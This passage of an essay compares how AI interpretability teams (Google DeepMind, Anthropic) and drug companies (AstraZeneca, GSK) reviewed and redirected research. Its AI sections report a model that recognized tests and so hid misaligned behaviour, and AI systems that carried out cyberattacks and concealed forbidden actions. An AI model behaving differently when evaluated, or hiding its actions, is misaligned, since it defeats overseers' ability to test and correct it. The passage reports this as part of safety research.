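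| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activity | Nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training examples |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar kinds of example, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| About 20 features after extra SAE training on conversations | Closed about half of the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activity | Significantly worse than on the original activity |

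The last result suggests that the autoencoder discarded some information the task required. However, SAEs helped the team notice flaws in its data, such as requests from one source that tended to end in brackets. Removing these flaws probably made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned to look for brackets.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own." Other groups had also reported poor results using SAEs to steer models or make them forget information. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising. A related post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers, who "really wanted SAEs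 to win", tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Several weak results can together justify a decision that none would justify alone. Suppose the team had given SAEs a 50 percent chance of transforming interpretability, and each disappointing result was 1.5 times as likely if they wouldn't. After one such result, the chance would be 40 percent. After four independent ones, the odds against would be 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the chance would be about 16 percent. If the four results provided only as much evidence as two independent ones, the chance would still be about 31 percent. Independence matters here because Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. A review that counts negative results should check how many different people and methods produced them.

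In 2025 the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool and moved on to studying models trained to deceive, models that reason at length, and the differences between versions of a model. Smith and colleagues also wrote that they might return to basic SAE research if there were a particularly important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the method's main problems.

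### A schedule, an experiment or a person?

None of the team's accounts mentions a scheduled review. According to Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researchers themselves started the change by asking a different question. He felt he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when they were asking whether they were on track to break a model's activity down completely into readable parts. They then started asking what they could do with the technique, and the experiments that followed gave them the evidence for their decision.

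A scheduled review might not have helped much. If the team had held one in mid-2024 and relied on its usual measure, it would have seen its autoencoders improving and probably continued. A review might have saved several months if someone had insisted on a practical test, but a memo could have done the same.

Shah might have been the person to insist. The team later thanked him for being right about many of these points well before they were. He apparently had better judgement on some of them, yet he let researchers pursue an agenda he doubted. Leaders who want pluralism have to do this. In this case it may have delayed the change, though nobody would have objected to the delay if he had been wrong.

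The researchers who decided to leave SAEs had worked on them themselves, so escalation of commitment isn't inevitable. Low stakes may help explain the decision, since nobody seems to have lost a job or a team because of it, and the researchers could use their skills elsewhere. In this respect they were like the Howard Hughes investigators. A researcher whose position depends on one technique has much more reason to defend it.

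Still, an independent judge might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, publicly disagreed with Nanda, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not have won this test. He thought the test measured whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, so the failure should count against interpretability more generally. He didn't consider the winning linear probe an interpretability method, because it works without anyone understanding what it detects.

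Nanda replied that he had relied on the whole set of failures and on known defects in SAEs, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this test deserved. He also thought the size of the gap was a bad sign for SAEs specifically. The dispute matters for a review because it affects what happens next. If the tool is at fault, an interpretability team should try other tools. If Marks is right, leaders should perhaps also move some people out of interpretability, which is a less comfortable conclusion for the team. The judges should therefore agree beforehand on both the test and the decision each result would support.

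### Two-week checks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws on the team's experience to give general advice. It recommends choosing a meaningful goal for future AI systems and then a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

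The main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, largely because it could tell it was being tested. The goal was to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task was to suppress this awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, after which the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders didn't do better, despite all the work researchers had put into them.

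For exploratory projects that don't start with a proxy task, Google DeepMind suggests a small version of a strategy review. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that could confirm what they have found. They should preferably discuss the results with someone outside the project. If they haven't found such a task but want to continue, they can set one more fixed period. Google DeepMind advises against a second extension.

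This limits how much time anyone can waste, but some good projects will need longer. Suppose a good project takes six weeks on average to produce its first promising result, with the same chance of doing so in any week. The chance of a result within t weeks is

1 − e^(−t/6),

which is about 28 percent for two weeks and 49 percent for four. A strict rule with one extension would therefore stop about half of these projects before they had shown anything. That could still be worthwhile if the lab has plenty of other ideas to try.

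A project that Lindsey was supervising illustrates the risk. It began with a vague question about what a model's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear objective. They eventually found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent the character, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can work with looser limits because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. It also says that the right period varies, and that researchers who see signs of progress can choose to continue.

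In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected to its emphasis on theories of change and on results within about ten years. He argued that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and that this way of thinking steers people away from major discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since an organization may make most of its progress that way and still need a few people who aren't looking for small improvements.

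Google DeepMind partly agrees with Ngo. It reports internal disagreement about how much to prioritize curiosity-driven work, and it calls the ambitious goal of fully reverse-engineering a model "one bet among several". But it also wants people to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. This could create the same difficulty as an approver who relies on the assumptions that a project's researchers dispute. An approach that would be useful only when nearly complete will look bad at every review until then. An organization that wants to continue such work could set different milestones for it, or exempt a small fixed budget from the task requirement.

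### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction, for somewhat different reasons. Its main agenda had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

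Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also emphasizes that the team's circumstances had changed. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were starting to work well enough for the company to use in monitoring, though not as its main defence.

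| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous agenda | Sparse autoencoders, in the hope of reverse-engineering models | A full account of models' mechanisms |
| Main reason for the change | Poor results on practical tasks | Urgent new needs, together with slow progress on the full account |
| Timing | A decision in 2025, after months of tests | A gradual shift over about a year, which Lindsey explained in December 2026 |
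| Scheduled review | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Anthropic could have missed most of these reasons if it had reviewed only its interpretability results. Reviewers should therefore also consider what has changed since the last review, both in the technology and in what colleagues need. Anthropic's experience also shows why "change" should be a possible outcome. Monitoring and interpretability are rivals at the example lab, but Anthropic's new monitors depend on interpretability, a combination that someone who could only choose between the two agendas might never have found.

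Each change seems reasonable, but together they mean that two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from the same ambitious goal in less than two years. Neither has abandoned long-term research. Anthropic's plans still include basic science on how models think and generalize, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included new work on SAEs by researchers in its fellowship programme. But a review inside either company would not have to consider how much of the field was moving in the same direction. A lab that values pluralism across the field could ask its reviewers to check what other labs have recently stopped doing.

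### AstraZeneca's review of its own failures

The drug company AstraZeneca has published the best-known figures on what happened after a large research organization reviewed its own record. In *Lessons Learned from the Fate of AstraZeneca's Drug Pipeline* (2014), Cook and colleagues examined the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, when its productivity was below the industry average, to try to find what separated the projects that survived from those that failed.

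Projects did better when genetic evidence linked the disease to the drug's target, the molecule in the body that the drug is meant to affect. Among projects that reached phase II, when companies first test whether a drug works in patients, 73 percent of those with such evidence were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43 percent of those without it. Cook and colleagues also criticized the company's earlier emphasis on the number of drug candidates, which had encouraged teams to move weak projects forward.

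The company used this review to develop a framework of five requirements, known as the five Rs: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Teams now had to show, for example, that a drug reached the relevant tissue and that they knew which patients were likely to respond. The company had therefore decided in advance what question later project decisions would address and what evidence they would use. It also tried to build a culture of "truth-seeking", in which teams would look for reasons to stop a project instead of hiding them.

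In *Impact of a Five-Dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), Morgan and colleagues report that the success rate from the nomination of a candidate drug to the end of phase III, the last large trials before approval, rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. The improvement is large, but the company's own staff reported it and compared only the periods before and after. The framework was part of a wider change of research strategy that began in 2011, so other parts of that change may have contributed. The success rate might also have recovered somewhat on its own after such a bad period. Since most drugs need more than five years to get from nomination to the end of phase III, some of the later successes must have begun before the company adopted the framework.

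A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. Suppose a company nominates 100 candidates and four succeed. If it could identify 79 of the failures in advance and refuse to nominate them, its success rate would be

4 ÷ 21 ≈ 19 percent,

with the same four medicines. This would still be valuable, because it would save the cost of 79 failed projects. But if the company refused 84 candidates, including one that would have worked, it would have

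3 ÷ 16 ≈ 19 percent,

and one medicine fewer. The success rate is the same in both cases because it leaves out false rejections.

Most of AstraZeneca's later successes involved established targets. A framework that requires strong evidence about the target would be expected to produce this result, since scientists have more evidence on targets they have studied for years. Such a framework may be sensible for a company that needs medicines, but this record provides little support for using one to protect unfamiliar ideas. An AI lab that required similar evidence from every safety project would probably favour methods that already have benchmarks, tools and many papers.

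### Reviews that can reopen work

Leaders hold reviews largely to stop work that isn't succeeding, so regular reviews can easily reduce the number of approaches. Suppose an organization starts with ten and stops each one with probability s at every review. If it also starts or reopens each inactive approach with probability o, the share that is active will eventually settle around

o ÷ (o + s).

| Chance of stopping an active approach | Chance of opening an inactive one | Active after 5 reviews | Active after 10 reviews | In the long run |
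|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

If reviewers can only stop lines of research, the organization will eventually run out of approaches, even if each decision is sound. New ideas also arrive between reviews, but an organization whose leaders have strong views may not approve many of them. The review is one of the few occasions when those leaders have to look at the whole range of work.

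One remedy is to require every review to consider at least one neglected alternative in as much detail as the current agenda. Someone who believes in the alternative should present it, because an assigned advocate is likely to be less persuasive. The judges should then say what they would fund if they were starting again with the same people. They will rarely choose the alternative outright, but they could fund a scoping study of it so that they have some evidence at the next review.

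Another remedy is to record why work stopped and what would justify reopening it, since some reasons stop applying sooner than others. A project that stopped for lack of compute may become possible within a year, while one whose central assumption turned out to be false probably should stay closed. Other work is too early. For example, Google DeepMind thinks it will be important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words, but that this is hard to study productively until researchers know what such models will look like. The arrival of such a model would be an obvious reason to reopen the question.

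Smith and colleagues' conditions for returning to SAEs are a good start, but "significant progress" leaves a lot of room for judgement. A more precise condition might be that an SAE matches a linear probe on the harmful-intent task, which anyone can now try. Shah and Farquhar report that the team later released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools that includes SAEs for one of Google's open models, so outsiders can continue the research without training their own SAEs. Releasing the tools keeps the approach alive at a much lower cost than employing a team to work on it.

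Somebody also has to check whether the conditions have been met. If this is everyone's job, people will probably forget about the closed agenda within a few months, especially if its staff have left. An organization could assign each closed agenda to a named researcher, preferably one who regretted its closure, and give her half a day before each review to look for new evidence.

Stopping work can increase pluralism. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped concentrating on SAEs, its members spread out over several topics. The effect depends on how much work the organization stops. Closing a two-person project removes an approach and frees hardly anyone, while moving ten of the 30 people on a main agenda could staff three or four new agendas. Organizations that want reviews to widen their research should therefore start with their largest agenda, even though leaders usually feel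 the least need to review it.

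## GSK's small research units, 2008 to 2018

In 2008 the British drug company GSK broke up its early research into small teams of scientists. Each team got its own budget for three years and then had to request more funding from an investment board that included outsiders. GSK was trying researcher-led teams, longer funding terms and scheduled reviews together, in a research organization of more than 10,000 people.

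While GSK was running the small research units, it was also cutting staff, giving up laboratory space and signing deals with outside companies, so nobody can isolate the units' effect. Most of the evidence comes from what GSK told its investors and from interviews its managers gave to journalists.

### Why GSK broke up its research

GSK's patents were running out, and it had few new drugs to replace the old ones. BioWorld reported that its new approvals had stayed at two a year for a decade, all of them extensions of existing products.

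GSK had tried smaller groups before. After the merger that created it in 2000, it divided its research into centres of 300 to 400 scientists, which competed with each other for money. Senior judged in *GSK Tries to Mimic Real-World Biotech* (2009) that these centres had failed to make research more productive. José Carlos Gutierrez-Ramos, who ran one of them, thought they were too big to have a small biotech company's sense of ownership or appetite for risk.

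GSK also had a habit of reinvesting in the same areas of medicine. In 2007 it reviewed every area it worked in, and its annual report for 2011 explains that it wanted to leave behind "a static culture of reinvestment in existing areas". An organization's research can narrow in this way even if its leaders have no strong convictions, because existing projects have staff and managers to defend them.

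### How the units got their money

GSK called the new teams Discovery Performance Units. By 2011 it had 38, each with five to 70 scientists. Each unit worked on one disease or biological pathway and was responsible for its drugs up to the end of Phase IIa, the early part of Phase II. Separate teams then ran the larger trials.

Each unit wrote a multi-year business plan with targets and costs. The Discovery Investment Board reviewed the plan, suggested improvements and recommended how much to invest. Patrick Vallance, who ran drug discovery and development, chaired the board. The other members were senior research and commercial managers, and outsiders who knew about life-science investing or the insurers and health services that pay for drugs.

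These outsiders were presumably more willing than employees to call a project hopeless. But GSK had chosen them largely for their knowledge of markets, and the board judged units on likely financial returns as well as on science. The outsiders would not necessarily have supported a scientist whose theory of a disease contradicted Vallance's.

The three-year budgets were also not guaranteed. Vallance (2011), in *Cowen Healthcare Conference*, told investors that the board could take back a unit's money if the unit underperformed. But Gutierrez-Ramos offered scientists in his units cash bonuses for passing certain milestones, and at the end of the three years these could exceed a year's salary.

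Rewards of this kind can tempt a team to push a weak drug forward. Art Krieg, who ran a research unit at GSK's rival Pfizer, told Senior that his scientists had an advantage over a small biotech company because they didn't have to start a trial by a certain date to keep their funding and could stop if the science didn't support the drug.

### The first review

The first full review took place in 2011, in two rounds. Torsoli (2011) reported for Bloomberg that most unit heads defended their results in June and July before a panel that included Vallance and Moncef Slaoui, the head of research and development. In late October, the unit heads began returning to ask for money and set targets for the next three years. Robin Carr, who led a unit on lung damage, said the panel already knew much of what it would hear because it had followed the work throughout. BioSpace's *Drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline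 Creates “Dragon” Culture* describes how Kevin Lee, the head of a 60-person team, got halfway through his pitch without being asked a question and wondered what he had done wrong.

GSK also invited anyone on the staff to propose a new unit, and it received more than 50 replies that it thought worth considering. According to The Pink Sheet's *GSK Offers a Window Into Attempts at Biotech-like R&D*, these were the results for the existing units:

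| Result | Units | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 8% |
| Funding cut by more than 20 percent | 5 | 13% |
| Funding raised by more than 20 percent | 6 | 16% |
| Smaller change or none | 24 | 63% |

One of the surviving units split in two, and GSK created four new ones, bringing the total to 40. If all four had come from the open call, about 8 percent of the serious proposals would have succeeded.

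The total budget for discovery stayed the same. If all the units had been the same size and the six winners had gained exactly 20 percent, the new units and the winners together would have needed

(4 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 38 ≈ 14 percent

of the budget. So the review probably moved something like a seventh of the money, and most units could carry on much as before. GSK closed only half as large a share of its units as the share of investigators who lost their appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's lenient first review.

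But GSK also closed units outside the review. Between 2008 and 2011 it had already closed six, opened eight and changed the focus of four. In 2009 some people who spoke to Senior doubted that GSK would ever close a unit for missing its targets. By early 2012 it had apparently closed nine, though not necessarily for that reason. GSK did therefore select among its units, but gradually, and more between reviews than at the review itself. This suggests that a unit couldn't count on getting its full three years.

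It is harder to say whether GSK selected for good science or for agreement with its leaders. PharmTech's *GlaxoSmithKline Tracks R&D Performance* (2012) pointed out that the company's annual results did not identify the units that gained or lost. Some of the biggest choices were also about whole fields. Over about five years, GSK left hypertension, gut disease, pain, depression and anxiety, which Slaoui considered commercially unattractive or scientifically too difficult. Even an excellent plan for a new antidepressant would probably have had little chance, however fairly the board treated the units in the remaining fields.

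### Two respiratory units

Edith Hessel led a unit at Stevenage, north of London, that studied lung inflammation that existing drugs don't control. She joined from a biotech company after someone senior at GSK sketched the new structure for her on a napkin. The group was hierarchical when she arrived, and she reorganized it into smaller teams that mixed different skills. She wanted to stop scientists from finishing their own stage of a project and then just handing it to the next group.

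Her unit also changed how it looked for drug targets. Hessel's team started with patients, whereas researchers usually start with a theory of how a disease works and pick a molecule that is important in that theory. The team sorted people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting condition that makes breathing difficult, into groups that could make trials more efficient. It also avoided tests in live animals and used new, rapid screening methods. At the review, Hessel took pains to show the board that her group was "not on a fishing expedition", and the board gave her another three years.

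A group with an unusual method could therefore survive the review. But respiratory disease was GSK's strongest field, so the leaders could fund her without doubting their own priorities. GSK also chose to tell her story. It picked her and five other unit heads to speak to investors, and all six came from units that had passed.

Roberto Solari, who led an asthma unit at Stevenage, had left GSK in 1999 because he disliked its industrial approach to research. He returned in 2007 because the company seemed to be giving scientists more power. The new structure reduced his staff from 120 to 35. By the end of the review he no longer led the unit, and neither he nor GSK would say why. Christoph Westphal, another GSK research head, had predicted in 2009 that closing a unit would be "punishment for an idea, not an individual," but the work of Solari's unit continued under someone else.

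Competition between units could also discourage cooperation, because a scientist who helped a rival team might help it win money that her own team needed. Vallance said "38 silos" would be a disaster. He gave units credit for inventing molecules that other units then used, and some units did share scarce material such as donated human lungs.

### Claims of success

In February 2012 GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told investors that the company was "more confident than ever" that it had "the right model". He said its small research units had revived creativity. In Vivo's *How GSK Is Driving Early Stage Research In Its DPUs* reported that the units had passed 27 drug programmes on to late-stage development, and Witty expected another 30 over the next three years.

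But it was too early to know, because a drug takes about ten years to reach the market, as Fierce Biotech's *GSK shakes up R&D units during high-profile review* noted. A unit that began in 2008 would be likely to produce its first medicine around 2018. Many of the 27 programmes had probably started in the old centres, since three years is very little time to discover a drug and complete its early trials. Witty also pointed to the 15 compounds then in Phase III, up from six in 2006, but most of the 15 must have been older still.

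The financial evidence also mostly measured work that predated the units. GSK calculated that the expected return on its research had risen from 11 to 12 percent, but this figure covered products launched since 2009 and drugs already in later trials. It also relied on sales forecasts up to 2032. BioCentury's *GSK shuffling R&D units* reported that the increase came from lower costs and fewer late failures.

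Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, the chief science officer of Novo Nordisk, objected to the schedule because he thought companies should judge researchers when a product reaches a milestone, not on arbitrary dates. Vallance answered that three years was long enough to see whether work was on track. They may both have been right, since a board can tell within three years that a unit has missed its targets, but not whether those targets will lead to a medicine.

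Even ten years may be too short to judge a single unit. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. Suppose each unit puts three drugs into trials, and a few excellent units have twice the usual success rate. An ordinary unit then has a

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

chance of producing at least one medicine, and an excellent unit has a

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

chance. About half of the excellent units would have nothing to show for a decade of work.

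### New leaders in 2017 and 2018

Emma Walmsley became chief executive in April 2017. Fortune reported that within months she had replaced 40 percent of her top managers. In July, according to the transcript of GSK's *Investor event* (2017), she told investors that the company had spread its research money over many more projects than its competitors and spent less on each. She said this had arguably left some important drugs without the evidence they needed, and that the drugs GSK launched had some of the lowest peak sales in the industry. She announced that GSK would end, sell or find partners for 13 programmes in clinical trials and about 20 at earlier stages, and that 80 percent of research capital would eventually go to four areas: respiratory disease, HIV and other infections, cancer, and immune disorders.

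Hal Barron took over research in January 2018. In a July presentation (GSK, 2018), he described an organization that had been "spread quite thinly across many different programmes" and made its decisions by consensus. In 40 or 50 meetings with groups of 20 to 25 staff, he had repeatedly heard that few teams felt they had adequate resources. He reported that since April 2017 GSK had made 65 decisions to end, partner or divest programmes, 42 of them in clinical trials. This had freed more than 400 people for other work.

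Barron was describing research and development as a whole, and he didn't blame the units. His two complaints are slightly puzzling together, because an organization in which everyone has to agree before a project starts, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, should have too few projects. The most likely explanation is that GSK also needed broad agreement to stop them. If five people must all agree to end a weak project, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, they will end it only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), compared with 70 percent if one of them could decide alone.

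Barron wanted one person to be accountable for each decision. This could help pluralism, because one enthusiast can start a project that a committee would refuse, or hurt it, because one sceptic can end a project that a committee would have let continue. Barron wanted these people to take risks. He said that GSK should celebrate good decisions that turn out badly as much as those that turn out well, and that three failures in a row would be no reason to abandon a strategy with a 20 percent success rate. At that rate, three attempts will all fail about half the time.

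### What became of the units and their drugs

In November 2015, Witty said that about two-thirds of the original teams were still running, according to the transcript of GSK's *Innovative Pipeline* (2015). The company had replaced the others with new ideas. If the same share of teams closed each year, the annual loss was only about 6 percent. He also said that the units had discovered about a third of the work presented that day and were working on about two-thirds of it. Hessel was still there, and Vallance named her as one of GSK's leading scientists.

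A third is a respectable share after seven years, but GSK had selected the projects for investors, and Witty didn't compare the units with the old centres. He also didn't say which drugs the units had discovered, and GSK doesn't seem to have published a list of the medicines that eventually came from them.

In 2009 one of Gutierrez-Ramos's four units was studying epigenetic enzymes, which help control which genes are active. In 2018 Barron's list of promising cancer drugs included one that acts on this kind of gene control and had shown activity in patients. So GSK was still working in the field nine years later, after a change of leaders, although Barron didn't say who had discovered the drug.

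It isn't clear when the units ended. Fierce Biotech's *GSK shuffles R&D as research head John Lepore heads out the door* describes a later reorganization of research into three teams: one for respiratory disease and immunology, one for vaccines and infectious diseases, and one for cancer. These teams may contain smaller groups, but the structure is closer to the big centres of 2000 than to the 40 units of 2012. Barron was no longer in charge by then. City A.M.'s *GSK science chief to depart as pharma giant looks to revamp drugs* had reported that he was leaving for a start-up and that Tony Wood would replace him.

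### Did pluralism fail?

Walmsley's figures on peak sales are weak evidence that GSK gave many independent teams a fair chance and they didn't deliver, because most drugs on sale by 2017 must have been in development before 2008. She also blamed poor commercial decisions and slow clinical trials, which were mainly the responsibility of people outside the units. In Vivo's *GSK Woes Raise Big Pharma R&D Question* refers to the company's "various thwarted efforts" to become more productive by reorganizing, but as late as 2015, a profile in the medical journal BMJ, *Patrick Vallance*, called GSK's research productivity high.

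A second reading is that GSK supported too many projects with too little money. Walmsley, Barron and the staff Barron met all said roughly this. But Walmsley was mainly describing drugs in development. She wanted to keep a broad range of early research, which she considered important to long-term success. The units may have contributed to the shortage by doing what GSK asked. In 2011 the company spent £1.72 billion on about 30 drugs in late development, or £57 million each. If the units had supplied ten more each year, as Witty planned, and each had stayed in development for an average of four years, the same budget would have had to cover 40 drugs at a time, leaving £43 million for each, a quarter less. An organization that protects many early ideas needs to either increase its budget later or stop most of them.

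The third reading is that the new leaders simply had a different view. The timing fits, since the large cuts came within months of a new chief executive's arrival. Priorities also changed: GSK sold its cancer drugs to Novartis in 2014, but by 2018 it was hiring people to rebuild its cancer research. Each major reorganization since 2000 also followed or coincided with the arrival of new leaders. Still, Walmsley and Barron gave reasons beyond personal preference, including comparisons with competitors and complaints from their own staff. The complaints may be weaker evidence, because employees may tell a new boss what they think the boss wants to hear.

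The third reading best explains why GSK changed course when it did, and the second probably explains what the new leaders found. The first remains largely untested, because the change came just as the units' earliest discoveries should have been reaching the market. The units and their board existed because Witty, Slaoui and Vallance wanted them. Witty said in 2015 that Slaoui and Vallance had approved every decision to stop or continue a project. The units therefore had freedom in how they worked, but two people could still overrule any of them.

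### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Lee's team of 60 was one of GSK's 38 units, while many AI safety organizations have fewer than 60 researchers in total. A lab of 60 could form a dozen teams of five, though it would have much less money than GSK to move between them and fewer senior people to sit on a board. A three-year term is short for developing a drug but might cover several generations of AI models.

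Drug units can also succeed separately, because a company can sell an asthma drug and a cancer drug at the same time. It can sell a project it doesn't want to a competitor. But safety teams at an AI company may all need to change the same model, as they do at Google DeepMind, and a project that depends on access to that model has no obvious buyer.

Drug research and AI safety research differ most in how people find out who was right. A drug is eventually tested in patients and reviewed by a regulator outside the company. This is slow and expensive, but it can prove an entire board wrong. A safety method can pass every test on today's models and still fail on a later one. GSK's board could at least compare its units by their expected financial returns. A similar board at an AI lab would have to compare theories about systems that don't exist yet, and many of the outsiders best able to judge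 those theories work for the lab's competitors or for groups that depend on its cooperation.
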